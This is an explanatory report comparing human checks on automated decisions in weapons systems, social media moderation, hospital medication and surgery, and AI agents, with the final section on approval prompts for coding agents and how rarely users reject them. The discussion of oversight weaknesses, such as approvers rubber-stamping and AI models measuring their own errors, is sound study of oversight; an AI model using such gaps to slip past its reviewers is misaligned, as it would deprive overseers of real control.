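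The argument for responsibility still holds after this reply, but the responsibility should shift towards commanders. They had months or years to choose automatic mode, set the pace of approvals and decide how long to train the crews, while the officer who presses the button has a minute. The law can hold commanders responsible too. Requiring an approver's name does little for accountability if it draws attention away from the commanders. It does more if the approver has time to examine the evidence and can refuse without being punished.

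### What the UN decision leaves open

In November 2026 the member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially harmful weapons, agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

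The countries did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, notes that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so either country could also block the final text.

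Until the experts write that text, what a human would have to do also remains undecided. A rule that a person must approve each attack would be easy to write, and the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 could arguably have met it. A stricter rule could specify how much time approvers need, what separate information they must see and how armies should test whether approvers catch errors. It would be harder to negotiate and verify, and it would slow some defences that have to work within seconds.

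## Content moderation: human review of automated removals

A social media company can restore a post that it removed by mistake, so people can review its software's decisions before or after they take effect. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, do both. They have also expanded and cut back human review several times, after scandals, during a pandemic and to save money.

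### How a post gets removed

The details differ between companies, but the process usually has four steps:

1. **Score.** A *classifier*, software that has learned from examples that people labelled, estimates how likely a new post is to break the platform's rules.
2. **Removal or queue.** If the score is very high, the software removes the post by itself. If the score is less clear, the post goes into a queue for a human moderator. Posts with low scores stay up unless somebody reports them.
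3. **Appeal.** The user can ask the company to look again. A person usually does this, but sometimes software does.
4. **Outside review.** A user who loses the appeal can sometimes go to an independent body.

YouTube also automatically removes re-uploads of videos that it has already found to break its rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. One human decision, right or wrong, can therefore lead to thousands of automatic removals.

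Content moderation can fail by leaving harmful posts up or by taking acceptable posts down. Companies track the first failure with *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules, and the second with *precision*, the share of removals that were correct. If a company only changes the score at which its software removes posts, it improves one measure and worsens the other. A better classifier or a good human reviewer can improve both.

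### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. It chose to let its software remove more videos without human review, and warned that some of those removals would be wrong. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have left more harmful videos up.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the results for the first full quarter. The removal and appeal counts below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and MyJoyOnline. The last two rows are derived from the others.

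| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals doubled, and the number of videos that YouTube restored roughly quadrupled. This is some of the best evidence that human review before removal prevents wrongful removals. YouTube also says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged, so they were clearly not just approving the software's decisions.

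The true increase in wrongful removals may have been larger than the table suggests. Normally a removal can bring a *strike*, a penalty that can eventually lead to users losing their channel. During this period YouTube mostly did not issue strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, so users had less reason to appeal. They still appealed just under 3% of removals, about the same share as before.

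But the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing people from the process, because YouTube also set its software to catch more potentially harmful videos. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Some of the additional 5.8 million removals were harmful videos that reviewers would have missed or reached later. The company also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have affected how many succeeded.

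Facebook made the opposite choice from YouTube when it sent moderators home. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, removals fell steeply on both Facebook and Instagram. With fewer people to check uncertain cases, Facebook probably left up more harmful posts, while YouTube took down more acceptable videos.

YouTube soon began bringing reviewers back. YouGov reported that its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, explained that computers lack a human understanding of context. In the third quarter of 2022, YouTube removed 5.6 million videos, as many as just before the pandemic, according to Google (2022). This total does not show that accuracy recovered, because the software, the rules and the number of uploads had all changed by then. A proper comparison would need the share of appeals that succeeded in later quarters and would have to allow for changes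 in counting. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* lists several, including one to the appeals total in June 2020.

### The breast cancer posts

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms as part of a women's health campaign. Five of them showed nipples. Meta's rules ban most images of female nipples but allow them for breast cancer awareness. A classifier removed the post anyway, without human review.

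The user appealed to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions. The Board can order Meta to restore a post, but its broader recommendations are not binding. Meta restored the post in December, after the Board had chosen the case and the awareness month had ended. Meta then argued that the Board should drop the case, and that it did not matter whether software or a person had made the mistake.

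The Board disagreed. In the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, its decision of January 2021, it made six recommendations about automation. Meta should:

- improve its software's reading of text in images
- tell users which specific rule they broke
- tell them when software made the decision
- let them appeal automated nudity removals to a person
- continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals
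- publish how many automated removals it makes and how many of them people later reverse

The fourth of these adds a human checkpoint. The audit is closer to a seeded error test because it would measure mistakes that nobody had complained about.

The Board thought that the software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2023) instead explains that Meta cannot exempt every post containing such words, because people who post pornography sometimes add them to fool the classifier. Real awareness posts are also very rare compared with posts that break the nudity rules, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. A person can easily tell the two apart, which makes this a good task for human review.

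In July 2021 Meta improved its software's ability to find text about breast cancer and began sending more of these posts to human review. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that from 25 February to 27 March 2023, human reviewers received an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. The Oversight Board cites another Meta figure, 1,000 posts from 21 March to 18 April. The first figure is about 80 posts a day and the second about 35, although the periods overlap by a week. Neither source explains the difference.

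Meta did not disclose what the reviewers decided, so neither figure shows how many mistaken removals the change prevented. The total would be over 2,000 in a month if reviewers left up 90% of the 2,500 posts, but 250 if they left up 10%.

Meta has repeated the same kind of mistake. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* covers the removal of an educational video that a user in Spain had kept on Facebook for nine years. The Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 more posts from October and November 2024, including six drawings, which Meta restored only after the Board asked about them. These cases can't show whether the error rate has fallen since 2021, because the Board chooses its cases and Meta does not publish how many awareness posts it wrongly removes.

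Users must appeal to Meta before they can turn to the Oversight Board, so these cases show that Meta's own appeals process failed at least 15 times. The Board took this as a reason for guaranteed human review, which Meta had declined to promise. Meta says people already review most appeals except when it is short of staff. The Board did not say in its decision whether people or automated systems rejected these 15 appeals. If people did, a guarantee would not have helped, and Meta would need to give its reviewers better instructions or more time.

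The Board also considers that Meta never properly addressed the Board's request for an audit. Meta said it already does this work but published nothing to demonstrate it.

Human review on appeal can also restore a single post without fixing the cause of its removal. In another Oversight Board case, a reviewer had mistakenly added a cartoon to the database that Meta's software uses to remove copies. The Verge reports that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the database until the Board took up the case, so the software kept removing new copies. A rule that successful appeals trigger a review of the database would have been more useful than further appeals.

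### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires human involvement in appeals. Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain when a platform removes their post or refuses to remove one they reported.

If a complaint is justified, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rule that platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

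The rule allows software to make the original removal. It does not set a minimum time for human review or require the reviewer to reach a judgement before seeing the software's. A reviewer who agrees with the software after two seconds could arguably satisfy the wording. The requirement for qualified staff makes such a quick review harder to defend, but the article does not set a detection rate or require anyone to measure one.

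Users can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21 without first complaining to the platform. The body's decisions are not binding.

### What overturn rates can show

One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 and sided with the user in 88% of them.

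But most of these were *default decisions*. When a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user without seeing it. It did so in 72% of all cases, and in the great majority of disputes about suspended accounts. Defaults show that platforms often fail to cooperate, but not whether the platforms' original decisions were right.

In the roughly 2,900 cases where the centre did review the content, it overturned 59% of decisions. The rate depended on what the platform had done:

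| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left up a reported post | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 52% figure for removals probably makes them look worse than they are, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone who loses a post. People who feel wronged are more likely to appeal than those who know they broke the rules, who usually don't bother.

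The centre's 52% overturn rate is compatible with a platform that gets 90% of its removals right. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20% of users with a wrong removal appeal, but only 2% of the others do, there will be 20 justified appeals and 18 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would then overturn 53% of the appealed removals.

The main weakness of appeals is that their detection rate can't be higher than the share of wrong removals that users appeal. In the same example, even a perfect reviewer corrects only 20 of the 100 wrong removals, because the other 80 users never appeal.

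The platforms' own reviewers correct some mistakes, as YouTube's did in half of its appeals in spring 2020. The centre's figures show that many mistakes remain, but they don't measure how well internal reviewers perform, because some users come to the centre without complaining to the platform first. The centre's cases are also likely to include many borderline decisions on which reasonable reviewers disagree. A better test would give outside reviewers a random sample of complaints that the platform had rejected, without telling them the platform's answer.

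Outside review is also slow. The centre took 65 days on average. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as the rules required. Meta restored the photograph in March 2026. A delay of months may be acceptable for a photograph, but not for a post about an election the following week.

### Meta cuts back on automated removals

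In January 2025 Meta decided to reduce wrongful removals by limiting its software mainly to illegal and very harmful posts and waiting for users to report milder violations. The company estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

Meta audited its automated systems, switched off error-prone ones while it worked on them, and required more certainty before removing content. In some cases it also required several layers of review. Most of these changes were to the design of the automated systems, and the audits resemble what the Oversight Board had asked for four years earlier.

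Meta says it halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. These figures count mistakes, and a company that removes less will make fewer of them even if it is no more careful. Suppose a company used to remove 1,000 posts, 15% of them wrongly, and now removes 375, 10% of them wrongly. Its mistakes have fallen by 75%, from 150 to about 38, but the share of its removals that are wrong has fallen by only a third.

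Precision is a better measure, and Meta began publishing it later that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Removals seem to have become more accurate, but about one in 12 is still wrong. Precision can also change suddenly, as it did at the end of 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

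Meta's staff measure precision by labelling a sample of removals, and the company notes that the staff sometimes make mistakes. Meta may have two people label the same post and a third settle any disagreement. This check is more independent than the one most users get when they appeal.

Harmful content mostly stayed at about the same level, with one clear exception. The share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic posts roughly tripled:

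| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for those who label samples |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

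Meta also reported an increase in the second quarter of 2025 and attributed it to its changes to reduce mistakes. So the reform let more violent content through, but changes in labelling make it impossible to say how much of the tripling the reform caused.

SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, points out that in January 2025 Meta changed its rules, including those on hate speech, as well as its enforcement. A post that no longer counts as a violation is left out of the prevalence figures, even if it is as harmful as before. Stable prevalence therefore does not show that users saw the same amount of harmful content.

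### Language models replace reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators employed by contractors such as Accenture and more on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. By the middle of the year these models were handling half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta wants them to handle nine in ten requests for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

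Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. If reviewers wrongly removed ten posts in a hundred, the models would wrongly remove just under nine, so replacing these reviewers would make decisions slightly better.

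Some of Meta's employees dispute this. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) summarises Guardian interviews in which staff described "skeleton teams" and software that misses nuance, especially outside English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee told the newspaper it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a difficult case. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier monthly rate, but the count also depends on how many people know about the group and report to it.

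Both sides could be right, because a model can be better on average and still do badly in a particular language or on political satire. Such mistakes are hard to see in a worldwide figure. Precision did not fall in the first half of 2026, but Meta has continued to cut reviewers since then.

The change also makes Meta's mistakes harder to measure. The models learned partly from people's earlier decisions on appeals, so they may repeat those people's errors. Meta has also begun to use AI to measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the models that estimate how many bad posts remain are similar to the ones that remove posts, both may miss the same posts.

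### The Christchurch video

Relying on user reports works badly when a video can spread worldwide in minutes. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook's software did not detect the video. The company said fewer than 200 people watched live and the first user report came 12 minutes after the stream ended.

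By then people were copying the video. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. Its software blocked 1.2 million of these during upload, so about 300,000, or one in five, got through at first. Many users had cropped the video or filmed it from a screen, which made their copies harder for software to match to the original.

YouTube responded by temporarily letting its software remove suspected copies without waiting for human review, Mohan told The Washington Post. The company accepted that this would also take down some legitimate videos, such as news reports, and it made the same tradeoff on a much larger scale a year later.

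The lasting reform was a shared crisis protocol. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, now declares an incident when an attacker's video is spreading. Member companies then share *hashes*, digital fingerprints of the video and its variants, so that each company's software can block copies that another has found. People decide when to start the protocol and which videos to include, and software blocks the matching copies.

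The forum first used the protocol in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The attacker had streamed it on Twitch, a live video site. Twitch said about five people watched live, and some 2,200 saw the recording in the half hour before the company removed it. In May 2022 another gunman streamed a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, on Twitch, which ended the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began.

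This worked much better for the original stream, but copies still spread. One copy of the Buffalo video on another site, Streamable, had more than three million views before the site removed it, and a link to it stayed on Facebook for hours. Shared hashes help only companies that use them, and only against copies similar enough to match.

Two attacks on one site are too few to show a trend, and Twitch's fast response in 2022 may have been due more to its own monitoring than to the protocol. Platforms have not published comparable figures for each attack, such as how long the typical copy stayed up and how many people saw it. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much the protocol has reduced the spread of such videos.

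### The people in the queue

Moderators have little time for each decision. In 2017 The Guardian reported that Facebook's moderators often had about ten seconds. The Verge's 2019 investigation of a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, described about 1,500 decisions per moderator per week, which averages 96 seconds each in a 40-hour week without breaks. Many posts can be judged at a glance, but a long video or a joke in dialect takes longer.

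The contractor's target was 95% accuracy, and auditors checked about 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions a week. Such a small sample makes the score unreliable. A moderator who is right 95% of the time will make three or more mistakes in 50 audited decisions, and so miss the target, in about 46% of weeks. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the auditor, so moderators who want to keep their jobs may try to guess what the auditor would say.

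Actual accuracy seems to have been lower. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Meta reported a similar share of wrong removals in 2025, though the two figures measure different things.

The work can also harm moderators, who may spend their shifts looking at killings, child abuse and suicide. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a doctor diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder as part of another lawsuit. People who join a lawsuit are more likely to be ill than their colleagues, so these diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among moderators. But they are evidence of serious harm, and a good reason to let software handle the most disturbing material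 where it is accurate enough.

There is too little public evidence to tell how much moderators' accuracy falls during a shift. Research on review fatigue suggests that it should fall, and distress could make the decline worse. But classifiers fill the queue with suspicious posts, so violations are much more common there than bombs are in luggage, and moderators should be less likely than baggage screeners to miss something because it is rare. Meta could easily measure any decline by comparing audit scores from the first and last hours of a shift, or by placing the same known errors in the queue at both times.

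## Hospitals: double checks, checklists and stronger fixes

Hospitals have had a second person check medicines for decades, often in response to a mistake. Most of these checks are meant to catch human errors rather than machine errors, but the checker's task is much the same. Hospitals also repeat the same procedures thousands of times a week, so researchers can count errors instead of waiting for a rare accident, and can often compare doses, wards or hospitals that had a check with those that didn't.

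In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) believe that many English hospitals added double checks over the past 25 to 30 years because investigators of medication errors recommended them. For example, after a mistake with an intravenous fluid, a hospital might add such fluids to its list of medicines that need a second check. This history is poorly documented, but it would help explain why the 82 hospital policies they read differ so much. Of the policies, 78% require a double check for all children's medicines and 38% for intravenous fluids. While 63% require the check to be independent, only 26% explain how to do an independent check or why independence matters.

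### Nurses' double checks of children's medicines

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer then compared each dose with the child's records, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses (69%). Its policy explained in detail that the second nurse must work independently. Nurses usually did a *primed* check instead, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug:

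| What the nurses did when a double check was required | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These figures include every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing, and most were minor. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers estimated that a double check lowered the odds of an error by 11%, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Any modest benefit has to be weighed against about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital, since each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average.

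Double checks looked more useful when they were optional. Nurses chose to double-check 26% of these doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Nurses with less than two years of experience were especially likely to ask for a check. If they asked because they were unsure, the second nurse had a specific question to answer. But nurses who ask for a check when they don't have to may also be more careful in other ways.

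The hospital required independent checks, but nurses did primed ones 92.5% of the time. They did so few independent checks that the study could not show whether such checks work.

### Can a better double check work?

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies were of good quality, and only two of those compared error rates or error detection with and without a double check. In one of the two, on adult wards in Finland, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check.

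The other was a seeded error test, in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. In the single-check group, 91% of pairs missed a wrong dose, compared with 67% in the double-check group. All the double-check pairs noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check pairs. Both results favoured double checking, but the two groups were giving different drugs, and the difference for wrong doses could have been due to chance.

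The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, responded with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. ISMP agreed that good studies were scarce but still supported selective use of independent checks. Its *Independent Double Checks* cites two studies in which such checks caught 95% of errors. Both studies looked at errors in preparing and dispensing medicines, so their results may not apply at a patient's bedside. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when nurses did their double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. Because the sample is small, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%.

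Telling checkers exactly what to look for can help them catch many more errors. In a simulation that ISMP describes, nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. The value of a second check also depends on what caused the error. A second person is unlikely to repeat a random slip in arithmetic, but a confusing label can mislead both people even if they work independently.

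Even an effective check may not be worth the time it takes. In a trial that Kruse and colleagues published in 1992, wards for elderly patients had 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. Single checking saved an estimated 17 hours of nurses' time per 1,000 doses. If both figures are right, double checking took about 20 extra hours for each error it prevented, which would be worthwhile for a potentially fatal error but probably not for a vitamin tablet given late.

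Some hospitals have therefore tried removing double checks. PSNet's *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, a summary on a US government patient safety website, describes a unit that stopped requiring them except for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. Neither reported errors nor harm to patients changed significantly, but staff report only a fraction of errors, so this is weaker evidence than direct observation. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, plan to observe nurses before and after a similar change at six services in three English hospital organisations. Nurses there will still be able to ask a colleague about a particular difficulty, such as a complicated calculation. If this proves practical, a randomised trial could follow.

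### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11% to 7%.

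The results from individual hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The better timing convincingly explains most of that hospital's improvement. At another, staff already performed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and this did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group, and this drop could be due to better teamwork, chance or some other change at the hospital.

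Ontario got a very different result. In 2010 the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could easily have been due to chance.

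Lucian Leape, a leading patient safety researcher, thought Ontario's surgical teams had not really used the checklist, although hospitals reported using it in 98% of operations. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his argument that "it is not the act of ticking off a checklist that reduces complications". He expected that if hospitals made the form compulsory, someone would make sure every box was ticked.

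Nobody watched the Ontario operations to check Leape's suspicion that teams used the checklist poorly, and poor use is a convenient excuse for any checklist that fails. But video from another operating room shows that his suspicion was reasonable. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, researchers watched recordings of 45 gynaecological operations. The teams completed 47% of the checklist items, but the patients' records showed 89% as completed.

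The hospitals also introduced the checklist in different ways. Each of the eight hospitals in the study by Haynes and colleagues had a local leader, training, support from management and data about its own weaknesses. The checklist prompted three of them to redesign their process by giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. A hospital that only had to report its use of the form could skip all of this.

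The two studies' results on deaths are closer than they first appear. The four richer hospitals in the international study started with a death rate of 0.9%, not far from Ontario's, and the fall to 0.6% could have been due to chance. Ontario's figures make a halving of deaths very unlikely, but they are compatible with a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death, which could still save many lives.

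Mathias (2017) reports that deaths fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in 14 South Carolina hospitals that took part in a checklist programme, while they rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the state's other 44 hospitals. The researchers estimated the benefit at 22%. The programme was voluntary and, according to PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist based surgical safety collaborative*, included education and work on hospital culture. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and complete it may be improving anyway, so the 22% probably includes more than the checklist's effect.

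The same difficulty arises in Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* cites a 37% relative reduction in deaths there, with no similar trend in patients who did not have surgery, but the checklist was one part of a national safety programme. According to PSNet's *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Leape advised funding local efforts to adopt checklists instead of making them compulsory. The evidence mostly supports him, although no trial has randomly assigned hospitals to a mandate or to local support.

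### Why doctors override medication alerts

Prescribing software can warn doctors about an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs or an unsuitable dose. Doctors can dismiss most of these alerts, and usually do. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) combined studies of drug interaction alerts and found that doctors overrode about 90% of the alerts.

Nanji and colleagues (2018) studied three years of alerts at a large American hospital and judged about 60% of doctors' overrides appropriate. That share was 98% for alerts about duplicate drugs, but only 2% for alerts that suggested a different medicine because of poor kidney function. The total override rate, like an approval rate, therefore can't show whether doctors are ignoring useful warnings.

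Doctors seem to take interrupting alerts more seriously when they see fewer of them. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same information about drug interactions. The first hospital's software interrupted prescribers for every interaction. The second's sorted interactions into three levels: it blocked the most dangerous combinations, required a response to moderate ones, and showed the mildest as notes that did not interrupt. Prescribers at the second hospital accepted 29% of the moderate alerts, compared with 10% at the first. They accepted 100% of the alerts for the most dangerous combinations, compared with 34% at the first, but only because the software blocked those combinations. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

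### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Brian Strom and colleagues tested two kinds of alert in randomised trials, both published in 2010. Each trial concerned a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients taking the blood thinner warfarin.

In the trial with anti-inflammatory painkillers, one group of prescribers had to respond actively to the alert, while the other saw an ordinary one. The first group dropped the order after 25% of alerts and the second after 28%, so requiring a response did not help. This gives reason to doubt that making traders re-enter an order, as the EU markets regulator recommends, would help much by itself.

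In the other trial, the alert concerned an antibiotic and was close to a hard limit. Prescribers dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

By a rough calculation, the near-hard stop prevented about 85 risky orders. The trial did not measure how many of these would have caused serious bleeding, so it can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. To avoid dangerous delays, hospitals need to give doctors a quick way to get an exception to a hard stop.

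### The hierarchy of corrective actions

After a serious incident, many hospitals carry out a *root cause analysis*, a review of what went wrong and what should change. The National Patient Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, published guidelines for these reviews in 2015. They rank possible changes by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing:

| Strength | Examples |
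|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical redesign, simpler processes, *forcing functions* that make an error difficult or impossible |
| Intermediate | Checklists, more staff, better software, independent calculations by two nurses |
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, one nurse reviewing another's calculation |

The guidelines call for at least one stronger or intermediate action after each review. They class one kind of double check as intermediate and the other as weaker. The Sydney hospital's policy required the intermediate kind, but its nurses almost always carried out the weaker one.

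The cancer drug vincristine shows how a forcing function works. It is given into a vein and is usually fatal if injected into the fluid around the spine. A hospital can train its doctors, put warnings on the syringe and have two people check it. It can also supply the drug in a small drip bag, which is difficult to connect to a spinal needle. The bag makes the mistake much harder to make, even for a tired doctor who has read none of the warnings.

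### What hospitals choose after an incident

Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 root cause analyses from eight years at one American academic hospital. The reviewers had proposed 731 solutions. Training was the most common (20%), followed by changes to a process (20%) and reminders to follow existing policy (15%). Several types of incident recurred despite repeated reviews. This doesn't prove the solutions failed, because a large hospital will always have some surgical complications and the researchers did not compare incident rates with and without the changes.

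Hibbert and colleagues (2018) rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 reviews in Victoria, Australia. Only 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 72% of the reviews, there was no strong recommendation.

Weak actions are attractive because a review team can write a policy in an afternoon, but may have no budget to replace equipment and no power to make a manufacturer change a label. ISMP warns that hospitals often misuse independent double checks as a "quick fix" when a system needs a more fundamental redesign.

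### How good is the evidence for the hierarchy?

The ranking rests mostly on engineering judgement. It adapts the older industrial safety principle that removing a hazard is more reliable than telling people to be careful. Experts do not fully agree on the order. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, ISMP puts checklists and double checks together in fourth place out of seven, while the 2015 guidelines separate them.

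Outcome data support some of the stronger actions. At a hospital where nurses began scanning barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband, Poon and colleagues (2010) found non-timing errors in 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it. American veterans' hospitals searched their psychiatric wards for fixtures that patients could use to harm themselves, and removed or replaced those fixtures. Watts and colleagues (2012) found that suicides on these wards fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions. This was a before-and-after comparison, but the mechanism is plausible and the fall was large.

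Researchers have rarely tested a weak and a strong action against the same problem. Strom's antibiotic trial comes close, and it supports the hierarchy in one respect: the near-hard stop changed far more prescriptions than the ordinary alert. But the hierarchy ranks actions by how reliably they change what people do, and a reliable change can still cause harm if it delays treatment for patients who need it. Fatal mistakes with vincristine are too rare for a trial, so hospitals have to rely on engineering judgement to prevent them. Medication alerts appear thousands of times a day, so hospitals could test changes to them on some wards before introducing them everywhere.

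## AI agents: approval prompts and sign-offs after the incidents of 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A coding agent, for example, might change a file, run a test and try something else if the test fails. Agents can also delete data, send messages and change live websites, so their mistakes can do damage before anyone reads the result.

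A person can check an agent at four points:

- **Approving each action.** The agent stops before it runs a command and asks for permission.
- **Approving a plan.** The person agrees to the general approach, and the agent then works through it.
- **Interrupting.** The agent keeps going unless the person notices a problem and stops it.
- **Reviewing finished work.** The person sees the result when the agent is done.

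The first two checks come before the agent acts. Reviewing finished work is enough for code nobody is using yet, but not for an email the agent has already sent. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, thinks most software engineers now hand over a limited task and stay close enough to interrupt. They rely less on their own reading and more on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests.

### How often users approve

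Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so neither figure shows how carefully users read the prompts.

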